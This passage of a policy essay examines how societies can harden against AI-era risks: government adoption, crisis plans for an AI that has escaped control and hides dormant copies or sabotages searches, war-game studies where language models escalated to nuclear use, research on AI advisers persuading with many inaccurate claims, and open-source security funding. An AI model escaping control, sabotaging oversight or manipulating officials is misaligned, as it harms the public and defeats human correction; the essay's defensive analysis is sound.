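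The two findings are compatible, because an official may finish a briefing 26 minutes sooner and then wait two weeks for a minister to read it. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and neither trial tested whether officials made better decisions. A more useful trial for hardening civilization would measure how long a ministry takes to approve a waterworks repair with and without AI.

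Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that governments should not wait for perfect evidence before adopting AI. If companies adopt AI much faster than the US government, officials would struggle to understand or respond to what those companies and their systems do. The government may then adopt AI in a hurry during a crisis, when it has the least time to check the systems. Forethought therefore recommends that the government hire technical staff and remove barriers to adoption early.

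Jackson gives a reason not to treat adoption as a race. Suppose one government gains 10 units of benefit a year from AI but loses 6 to accidents and misuse. Another starts two years later, gains 8 units a year and loses 1. The first is ahead by 8 units when the second begins, but the second overtakes it less than three years later. Jackson also cites a survey of companies already using AI in which only one in five had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

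These arguments support starting early with uses that are easy to reverse. A ministry could ask for daily forecasts now and check them against events before it lets any AI agent send instructions to a hospital. Some governments have begun. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that Mantic has worked for the British government.

### Crises

AI speeds up information gathering in a crisis, but someone still needs the authority to act on the information. Gruetzemacher groups emergency measures for an AI that has escaped control by whether the AI is resisting. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, which governments could already install with fairly little political difficulty.

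An AI that is resisting would adapt, so people would have to respond in deliberate steps. They might first isolate a few computers, then shut down parts of the internet, and in the worst case cut off electricity to whole regions. Gruetzemacher wants governments to decide in advance who can authorise each step. They would also have to remove the AI before restoring power, because it might have left dormant copies on other machines. AI could help find those copies, but an AI adviser might sabotage the search.

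Hardening could make such decisions easier. A leader who knows that hospitals have generators and towns have stored food will be more willing to cut the power than one who expects thousands of deaths. In this case, ordinary preparations may do more than an AI adviser to improve how leaders decide and act.

Simulated conflicts give another reason for caution. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They often built up their weapons and, in rare cases, launched nuclear attacks. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned skilfully about each other's intentions, but at least one side used tactical nuclear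 weapons in nearly every game.

We can't infer from these results how often a real government with an AI adviser would escalate, because the models made the decisions themselves in games where nobody could die, whereas a human leader could reject their advice. However, the problem persisted from the 2024 models to the 2026 ones. Before using such an adviser, a defence ministry could test it on past crises where backing down was the right choice, with the names and details changed so that the model doesn't simply recall the answer.

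### Negotiation and verification

Some failures occur because no government wants to act alone. In a pandemic, each government may keep its vaccines because it expects the others to keep theirs. Forethought suggests several AI tools for reaching agreements in such cases.

An automated negotiator could search through far more possible deals than diplomats can. If ten issues each have two possible outcomes, there are 1,024 packages, and the AI could estimate each country's view of every one. Each government might also tell the AI in confidence the fewest doses it could accept for use at home, and the AI would reveal only whether a deal was possible. The governments would have to be sure that the AI kept those numbers private and didn't favour whichever country had built it.

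AI could also verify that countries keep their agreements. Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of powerful AI, but neither wants foreign inspectors to see its data centres. An AI inspector could examine the computers, report only whether the country had broken the limit, and then have its memory erased. If both sides trusted it, they might sign a treaty they would otherwise reject. The pause proposed by Kokotajlo's group would need something like this. But building an inspector that two rival governments trust is a hard security problem, because each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

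Forethought warns that these tools could also help small groups take and keep power. People who want to overthrow a government normally need many others to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk to the police. If AI did their planning and helped them make deals they could rely on, a smaller group might be enough. Tools for making binding commitments could also let a country extort concessions by binding an AI to carry out a threat automatically, which would give its rivals a reason to make their threats first.

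Who has access to the tools therefore matters as much as how well they work. An automated negotiator would spread bargaining skill if parliaments, opposition parties and small countries could use it, but would concentrate that skill if only a president's office could.

### Advisers that persuade

An AI that can explain a forecast to a minister can also persuade the minister to support a policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is. In one experiment, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

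The AI also changed people's behaviour. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when they were getting inaccurate ones.

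Expertise may offer officials only limited protection against AI persuasion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the participants were volunteers in an online study, and ministers have staff who can argue with the AI's advice. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an official who consults the same model every day would have less time to forget its arguments between conversations.

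An AI adviser can mislead even if it has no hidden motives of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the company that supplies a model can decide which positions it will argue for. If most ministries used the same model, that company could influence all of them at once, even if every political party had equal access to the model.

A ministry could reduce this risk by asking for probabilities and a short list of sources instead of an essay. Staff could check the claims before the minister sees them, and use a model from another company to write an equally long case for the opposite view. But a short answer leaves out information as well as persuasion, so officials would sometimes need the full argument. They could read it after recording the decision they would make without it.

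## Who pays for hardening and who owns it

Premise 5 is that someone pays for the work and has the authority to do it. A government can choose the right programme and have nobody willing to pay for it. Companies made the largest promises for software hardening in 2026, but much of what they promised was cheaper access to their own products.

### Why each firm waits for the other

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. When maintainers publish a fix for an image-processing library, every hospital can install it, including those that contributed nothing.

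Suppose a bank and a retailer both depend on the same free software library. Fixing a flaw in it would cost either company $60,000 and save each $100,000 in expected losses. The bank gains $40,000 if it fixes the flaw itself, $100,000 if it waits and the retailer fixes it, and nothing if both wait. The retailer faces the same choice, so each has a reason to wait for the other to act.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma and can estimate how often nobody volunteers. Suppose neither firm knows what the other will do. The bank will be undecided between repairing and waiting only if both earn it $40,000 on average, which requires a 40 per cent chance that the retailer makes the repair. By the same reasoning, the bank also has a 40 per cent chance of making it. The chance that neither does is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. With 1,000 firms, the chance that nobody makes the repair rises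 to about 60 per cent, even though any one of them would profit from paying for all of it. A library that many firms use can therefore be less well protected than one with few users.

If the repair cost $60,000 and saved each firm only $40,000, neither would pay for it alone, even though together they would save $80,000. The two could agree to share the cost, but agreement would be much harder among thousands of firms.

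### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. On a low island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land, the flood comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest effort. When several missile-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters. In other cases, such as filling sandbags, everyone's efforts add up.

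Hal Varian applied this to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). He found that when reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, the participant who gains most relative to their costs tends to do the work while the others contribute nothing. When it depends on the weakest effort, the participant who gains least relative to their costs determines how much effort everyone makes. Adding participants makes a system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

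| What sets the level of protection | Examples in hardening | Where extra money helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Searching code for flaws, sampling more sewers and airports | Wherever the work is cheapest |
| Best effort | Designing a vaccine, writing a patch | The few strongest teams |
| Weakest effort | Installing patches across a connected network | The organisation furthest behind |

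Patching needs funding both to write patches, since one good patch can serve the whole world, and to install them everywhere, since a single unpatched laptop can let a criminal into a water company's network. Biosurveillance is harder to classify. It depends mostly on total effort, because more sites improve coverage, but one laboratory that identifies a new virus can warn everyone. If the outbreak starts in a country with no testing, the weakest effort determines how late the warning comes.

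### The people who maintain shared code

Much of this work falls to people nobody hired to do it. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes an October 2026 report by The Data Drop on 23 critical projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. The list is small and hand-picked. It includes SQLite, a database program with perhaps a trillion copies in use, whose four maintainers fund their work by selling support. Paul Eggert maintains the main time-zone file for Linux systems without pay. In September 2025, Nick Wellnhofer stopped maintaining libxml2, which many operating systems use to read a common file format, after years of work for little income.

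Such projects seldom start out as infrastructure. Vlad Korsunsky of the security firm Tenable told the journalist Eoin Higgins that people often write a program to solve their own problem and then share it, and "nobody really plans for it to become business-critical". The company Tidelift had earlier surveyed more than 300 maintainers. Sixty per cent called themselves unpaid hobbyists, and 13 per cent earned most or all of their income from the work, according to Security Magazine's *Over half of maintainers unaware of new security standards initiatives*.

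Funding tends to come after a disaster. *Open Source Project Health* (2020) recounts that a few unpaid developers were maintaining OpenSSL, which most web servers used for encryption, when researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The flaw had been there for two years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency now helps fund OpenSSL and Log4j, in which a notorious flaw came to light in 2021.

AI has increased the maintainers' workload faster than their pay has risen. OpenSSL's security team used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

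In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help with this. Alpha-Omega, one of the two funds managing the money, hopes to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. The grants would come to $125 per project if they were split equally among just 100,000. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said grants alone would not solve the problem, because maintainers also need help sorting the reports.

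### What the AI companies offer

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and its sister organisation OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Credits are less useful to a maintainer than cash because they pay only for Anthropic's AI, and Glasswing's record suggests that a shortage of people holds up repairs. If a maintainer costs $200,000 a year, $4 million would employ 20 for a year, and $100 million in cash would employ 500. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes.

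OpenAI promised a larger sum in September, $1 billion in subsidised access to its own security tools, according to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that the offer includes training and technical help, and goes first to operators of essential services in the United States. This at least directs help to organisations like the water company, which an operating-system maker's patches might never reach.

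The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has a separate and potentially much larger budget. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on curing diseases and one on "AI resilience", but has not said how it will divide the money.

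In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026), the foundation's chair, expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on those two programmes, as well as on employment and community projects. It paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024. But even if all of the new spending counted towards the $25 billion, the commitment would take 25 years to fulfil at $1 billion a year. That is far longer than most estimates of the time window, so the rate of spending matters more than the total. The resilience programme begins with children's safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Biosecurity is a sensible choice, since far fewer companies can profit from detecting a new virus than from patching a bank's software. However, the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so it has a financial interest in the company whose effects it is preparing society for.

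OpenAI also gives away some AI for biology. In May 2026, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that OpenAI would offer its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to developers it had vetted and to US government partners. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI covers the cost of access, and the first partners include CEPI and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

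### Lightwell and Akrites

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell repairs. In May 2026 Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a "$5 billion commitment" with more than 20,000 engineers. The project's first users were eleven large financial firms, including JPMorganChase and Visa. The announcement gives no period for the spending. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, 20,000 full-time engineers would cost $5 billion a year, so the companies must be counting many people who will work on Lightwell only part-time or briefly.

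IBM (2026) dates the commercial launch to 8 July. Subscribers to the basic service get a library of repaired packages, with more than 6,500 at launch. Subscribers to the premium service can also report a flaw in the exact version of a program they run. Red Hat's engineers then assess it, write a fix for that version, check with the project's maintainers that the fix is acceptable, and deliver a finished, digitally signed copy. The premium service therefore provides the kind of backport that Nisimi found missing and that volunteers have little reason to write.

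By October, Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Java libraries, according to a Red Hat count reported by Infosecurity Magazine. By comparison, maintainers had patched 629 flaws through Glasswing by early November, though nobody has shown that the two sets are equally serious. Red Hat's count doesn't measure how many machines now run the fixes.

Members of Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, share the expense of repairs. The founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Citi and Red Hat. Each member pays fees and lends one to ten engineers, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). The roughly 20 founders would therefore lend 20 to 200 engineers in total, at most a hundredth of the number IBM and Red Hat announced.

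A small team can still save a lot of work by coordinating reports. Akrites received thousands of reports within two months, and about 30 per cent were duplicates. If 20 companies find the same flaw, its response team can send the maintainers one report with a proposed fix. In their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' members also agreed to measure success by how many patches people install. Installed patches are a better target than the number of findings, though they are harder to measure.

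Anyone may copy and change open-source code, but only the maintainers can publish the official version, which other programs download automatically. When a critical package has no maintainer, Akrites promises to become its "maintainer of last resort". It will need the websites that distribute packages to cooperate, or users may keep downloading the old version. Those websites would also have to be sure that the maintainer had really gone, since an attacker could make the same offer.

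Coordination is itself a public good, and several groups want to provide it. SecurityWeek noted that the security firm Chainguard announced a similar coalition, Athena, less than two weeks before Akrites appeared. Poireault counts at least five such projects within about two months, so maintainers could end up dealing with five coordinators.

### Governments and philanthropy

Governments have the clearest reason to pay for public goods, because they can tax everyone who benefits. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds several important software projects, which also benefits users outside Germany. The Open Technology Fund, part of a US government agency, helped add a second login check to PyPI, the main repository of Python libraries, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Case for Supporting Open Source Infrastructure*. That check makes it harder for attackers to slip malicious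 code into thousands of programs.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and works to get them patched. It relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it will get little new money. The Department of Defense is also expected to be involved, which may make some researchers hesitate to report flaws to the clearinghouse, because armed forces keep some flaws secret to use in their own operations. In biology, American public spending is falling, and the CDC's budget for genetic surveillance is less than half its former level.

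Philanthropists can act faster than governments and fund work that has no customers. The Ford Foundation published Eghbal's *Roads and Bridges*, on the unseen labour behind shared code, long before AI made the shortage of maintainers urgent. But a foundation can change its priorities, and a maintainer with a one-year grant may have to spend part of that year looking for the next grant.

The providers differ as much in who controls the work as in how much they spend:

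| Provider | What it has promised | Who decides | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Glasswing | $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Anthropic | Selected technology firms, a bank and makers of critical software |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge | $1 billion in subsidised access | OpenAI | US operators of essential services |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, including disease research | The foundation's board | Its grant recipients |
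| Lightwell | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | IBM and Red Hat | Subscribers, starting with financial firms |
| Akrites | Members' fees and one to ten engineers each | The Linux Foundation and members | Users of the projects it repairs |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Public grants | The German government | Users of the projects it funds |

### Who should receive defensive AI first

When only a few organisations can safely have a powerful model early, someone has to choose them. The case for letting the developer choose is mainly practical. The developer knows what the model can do, can vet applicants within weeks, and can cut off a customer who misuses it. A legislature might not pass the rules before attackers catch up. For patches to shared software, Varian's analysis also supports giving strong teams access first, because everyone can use the best patch.

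The case against leaving these choices to a private company is that they affect people who have no say in them. Suppose a developer gives early access to 50 American utilities and none in Kenya. The Kenyan utilities will be no safer when attackers obtain a similar model, and they can't appeal the decision or vote out the developer's board. A developer also has commercial reasons to favour large customers and partners over rivals. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. These companies are obvious choices for technical reasons too, so favouritism is hard to detect from outside.

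A developer's judgement seems good enough for the first few weeks and for software that nearly everyone uses. It is a much weaker basis for choosing which hospitals and waterworks get help, because that means deciding whose safety matters most. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be best placed to run such work in the medium term. In October, it opened its programme to applications from security professionals, with three levels of access, but it still judges the applications itself. A reasonable next step would be to publish the criteria and set up an outside panel to hear appeals.

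### Selling fixes to paying customers

Steady subscription income lets a company that sells repairs employ people for years. Its customers also tell it which old versions they use, whereas a donor would have to guess. Poireault quotes Quincy Castro of Chainguard as saying that banks were using AI to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. If the banks pay for the fixes and the seller shares them, everyone else benefits at no extra cost, much as in Varian's total-effort case.

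Whether the arrangement serves the public depends on that last condition. When Red Hat launched the two services, it described its model as "upstream-always", meaning it submits every security fix to the original project. But a project may accept the fix only for its newest version, and a hospital running an older version would still need the backport that subscribers get. Mehran Farimani, whose company RapidFort also belongs to Akrites, warned against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls". He has a commercial interest because he sells a competing service, but vendors that each maintain their own repaired versions may still duplicate much of each other's work.

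The timing of patches is a more serious problem. The premium service lets participants keep a flaw secret while Red Hat repairs it. Only financial firms could join at launch, and IBM now describes the first participants as pre-selected critical infrastructure in the United States. Secrecy protects everyone until a patch is ready. But if subscribers can install it before others, a criminal who gets the patched version can compare it with the old one to find the flaw, then attack everyone still waiting.

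The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about a flaw. If each of the eleven original firms had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent. With 200 firms, it would be about 87 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*, Akrites starts every report at the strictest level of secrecy, where only the team assigned to the case can see it. For flaws in widely shared code, this rule is better than giving subscribers early access. Companies could still charge for backports, testing and installation, because paying customers would get faster service without exposing anyone else.

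### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm that flaws in its products cause to others. Suppose the maker of the water company's controller could spend $2 million on better code and prevent $5 million in expected losses, all of which fall on its customers. At present it has little reason to spend the money. If it had to compensate customers for those losses, it would save $3 million by improving the code.

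Varian argued in 2000 that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. That is usually the firm that sells the product, since an unpaid maintainer who faced a lawsuit would probably stop maintaining the code. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) follows this approach. It covers software but exempts open-source code supplied outside commercial activity, though a manufacturer that builds such code into its product can still be liable.

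Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm's expected loss is only $100,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk, but they have little experience with attacks by AI.

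### Purchase guarantees

A government can promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a set standard. Suppose a broad vaccine costs $400 million to develop, has a 50 per cent chance of working, and would have few buyers before a pandemic. A promise to buy $1 billion of it gives the developer an expected income of $500 million, enough to justify the attempt, and the government pays nothing if the vaccine fails. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation backed a similar $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Suitable vaccines were already far along in development by then, so the commitment is better evidence that guarantees expand production than that they lead to inventions.

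A purchase guarantee requires the buyer to define success in advance. That is fairly easy for an air filter, which must clean a certain volume of air quietly. For a vaccine against a virus that hasn't appeared, the contract would have to rely on an immune measurement that might not predict protection. Guarantees would work badly for vulnerability reports, because a government that paid a fixed sum for each report would receive thousands of trivial ones. They could work for translating old libraries into Rust, as long as the buyer had stronger tests than the ones that let so many faulty translations through.

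### Computing power reserved for defence

Developers could also set aside a fixed share of their computers for defensive work. A share keeps its value better than credits do. If the price of using a model doubles, $100 million in credits buys half as much work, but a reserve of 2 per cent of a company's computers doesn't shrink, and it grows as the company does. The reserve could run many kinds of defensive work that no customer pays for, such as nightly checks of old software versions for missing fixes.

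A promise to reserve computing time for defenders needs outside checks. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received it. An auditor could measure how much computing time defenders got, but someone would also have to decide what counts as defence, since attackers and defenders search programs for flaws in much the same way. If defenders used the reserve only to find more flaws, they would lengthen the maintainers' queue, so part of it should go to tests, patches and trial installations.

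### Public money for people and installation

Public funding is the best remedy for work that no customer pays for and no one can be sued for neglecting. Paying two maintainers $150,000 a year each on 1,000 critical projects would cost $300 million a year, 6 per cent of the sum IBM and Red Hat announced. The money would take time to spend well, because new maintainers need months to learn unfamiliar code and must earn the trust of existing ones. Committing several years of funding at once would therefore help more than an emergency grant after the next vulnerability like Heartbleed.

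The weakest organisations need money too, and few of the programmes of 2026 were designed for them. Suppose a new controller would cost the water company $500,000. It would save the company $200,000 in expected losses and the people of the town another $2 million, mostly by preventing illness and lost work. The company won't buy it without help, but a grant of $300,000 would cover the difference and bring the town benefits worth several times as much. The government could hold back the last part of the grant until the controller is running.

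## Structural reasons attack may gain more than defence

Even if someone pays for the water company's new controller, criminals with the same AI may find new ways in faster than the engineers can close them. Premise 6 is that near-term AI won't help attackers more than defenders in the meantime. People who doubt it usually argue that attackers have built-in advantages, and that AI makes these matter more.

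The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. If a water company spends $1 million on security and a gang needs $3 million to break in, the ratio of attack to defence spending is 3 to 1. The balance depends on what the attacker wants, since stealing customers' addresses might be cheap while poisoning the water might be very expensive.

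Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the ratio can also change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good because an army can go round it, but a wall twice as long may stop the army completely.

### Speed and permission

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy among the attacker's advantages. A criminal can try an attack on a town's water pumps right away, and loses nothing if it crashes them. The utility's engineers need a manager's consent, a test on a spare controller and perhaps a regulator's approval before they change the system, because a mistake could cut off the town's water. Attackers also choose the target, the time and the goal.

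An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026 shows how much permission and organisation can matter. Once inside the network, AI agents carried out the attack without human direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) reports a Symantec analyst's timeline, in which detection took 19 minutes, the response began only 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. Instant detection would therefore have shortened an incident of more than a day by only 19 minutes.

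Defenders could save time by deciding beforehand which connections staff may cut without asking anyone. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* recommends agreeing on such emergency restrictions in advance.

Attackers face limits too. Lohn notes that an attack takes time, has to get past every layer of defence and may provoke escalation. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that if fear of retaliation is what holds attackers back, automating part of their work may not lead to many more attacks. This argument applies better to governments than to criminals whose own country won't prosecute them.

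### Patches as instructions

Attackers can compare a patched program with the old version, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is. If an update to the hospital's image library adds a length check, an attacker can guess that an over-long title will crash any scanner without the update. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that this suits AI because the AI needs to read only the two versions and the maker's notes, while finding an unknown flaw may require searching a whole program.

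Attackers can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. If attackers can find a flaw from a rumour, fixing it privately before announcing it protects users much less.

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP leaked before their patch was ready. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch came out.

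Attackers can't use a patch against machines that have already installed it, so automatic updates are a partial answer. Finding the flaw before the software is released is better still. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, mention that Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite in time to fix it before release, so no vulnerable version was in use.

### Targets that used to be too much trouble

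Murphy and Stone are more worried about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks. Many such businesses have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better uses for their time.

Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of a hacker's time and brings in $2,000 on average, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack makes an average profit of $1,900, as would the same attack on each of ten thousand similar firms. The firm has become a target even though its defences are no worse than before.

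Old equipment is especially exposed to this change because its owners often can't patch it at any price. Eurasia Review describes attacks on refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 French supermarkets. Few criminals would have studied such controllers when each attack needed an expert.

Large suppliers give small organisations some protection. A shop that keeps its records on Google's servers benefits from Google's security team without hiring anyone, but a water company gets no such help with its pumps. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more on security only after an attack has cost them a lot.

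### Diseases that spread by themselves

Someone who releases a contagious virus needs to do nothing more, because each infected person passes it on. A vaccine doesn't spread this way, so people have to make and deliver every dose. This is probably the clearest case in which attack takes less effort than defence.

However, the attacker first has to make the virus, and good advice may not be enough. In a randomized trial run in summer 2025 and published in 2026, the research group Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

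The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that it gave them no help. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

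The trial shows why written tests can exaggerate the danger. A model may outscore experts on questions about virology, as SecureBio found, and still be unable to teach a beginner to keep cells alive in a dish. But a trained biologist already has those practical skills, so AI might help her more than it helped the novices.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models have no safeguards that their makers can enforce. They are several months behind closed models in hacking ability, but an attacker can make up some of the difference with extra computing power.

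*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, by working on each problem for longer and combining its attempts. Restrictions on the best models will therefore protect people for less time than one would expect from the models' ordinary test scores.

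The hardware is also cheap. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates that the model size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide enough computing power for any of the fraud and disinformation campaigns simulated in the paper. The paper doesn't prove that such small models would succeed at them, and breaking into a well-run network is harder than writing convincing scam emails.

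Considering safeguards alone, open-weight models probably help attackers more than defenders. A hospital can use one to examine its software without sending private code to another company, and a volunteer maintainer doesn't have to apply for access. But most honest defenders could use a closed model instead, while a criminal whom every AI company would ban could not.

### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model explains how the same AI could help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any one of them with chance *p*. Attackers have a secret flaw to use when they have found it and defenders haven't. The chance of that is *p* × (1 − *p*), so on average attackers hold

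*100 × p × (1 − p)*

flaws that nobody has patched. If *p* is 0.1, they hold 9. Better AI that raises *p* to 0.5 increases the number to 25, the highest it can be. If AI keeps improving and *p* reaches 0.9, the number falls back to 9, and when both sides find everything, it is zero.

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so most of what attackers find stays useful to them. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers can find very few that defenders have missed. Giving both sides better tools could therefore make the world less safe before making it safer.

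The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent and that nobody adds new flaws. If both use similar AI and find mostly the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula suggests. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders can find them, *p* may never get close to 1.

The two sides may also differ in skill. If a program has 100 flaws, and attackers find each one with chance *a* and defenders with chance *d*, attackers hold 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws that defenders have missed. When both chances are 0.5, attackers hold 25. If a developer gives its new model to defenders first, raising *d* to 0.9, that number falls to 5. If attackers get the model first, raising *a* to 0.9 instead, it rises to 45. Defenders who own the program's source code have a similar advantage over outsiders who see only the finished product, except with open-source software, which everyone can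 read.

### What installation delay does to the result

The model leaves out installation delay, during which a patch may show the flaw to attackers who had missed it. Let *u* be the share of released fixes that a machine still lacks. If attackers can turn every released patch into an exploit, the number of flaws they can use against that machine is

*100 × p × (1 − p) + 100 × p × u*

The first part is the number of flaws that only attackers have found. The second is the number that defenders have found and fixed, but whose fix hasn't been installed on this machine.

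| Machine | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs every fix at once (u = 0) | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Lacks a fifth of the fixes (u = 0.2) | 11 | 35 | 27 | 20 |
| Lacks half of them (u = 0.5) | 14 | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| Never installs any (u = 1) | 19 | 75 | 99 | 100 |

Better AI eventually removes the danger for a browser that updates itself. On the machine that lacks half the fixes, the number of usable flaws rises to about 50 and stays there. Attackers can use every flaw that defenders publish in the water company's twenty-year-old controller, so the company is worse off the more flaws defenders find. Murphy and Stone similarly say that the scaling result is relevant only to companies that invest in defence.

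The table shows a worst case, because attackers don't turn every patch into a working exploit. Defenders still have reason to look for flaws, since attackers will look anyway. But the risk that attackers will turn patches into exploits makes it much more valuable to fix code before release and to replace equipment that nobody can update.

### How fast attackers moved in 2026

Measurements of attackers' speed seem to conflict. Google estimates that the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The Zero Day Clock, which measures from a flaw's public disclosure, puts the average at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, with a projection of one minute for 2027.

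These averages can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 10, 10 and 12 days after theirs. The average is −7 days, although defenders had at least ten days to install three of the four patches.

Medians are less sensitive to such extremes. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some of that fall may be because the large number of new CVEs gave attackers a wider choice of recent flaws. Exploitation by the day of publication became less common, falling from 29 to 23 per cent of exploited flaws.

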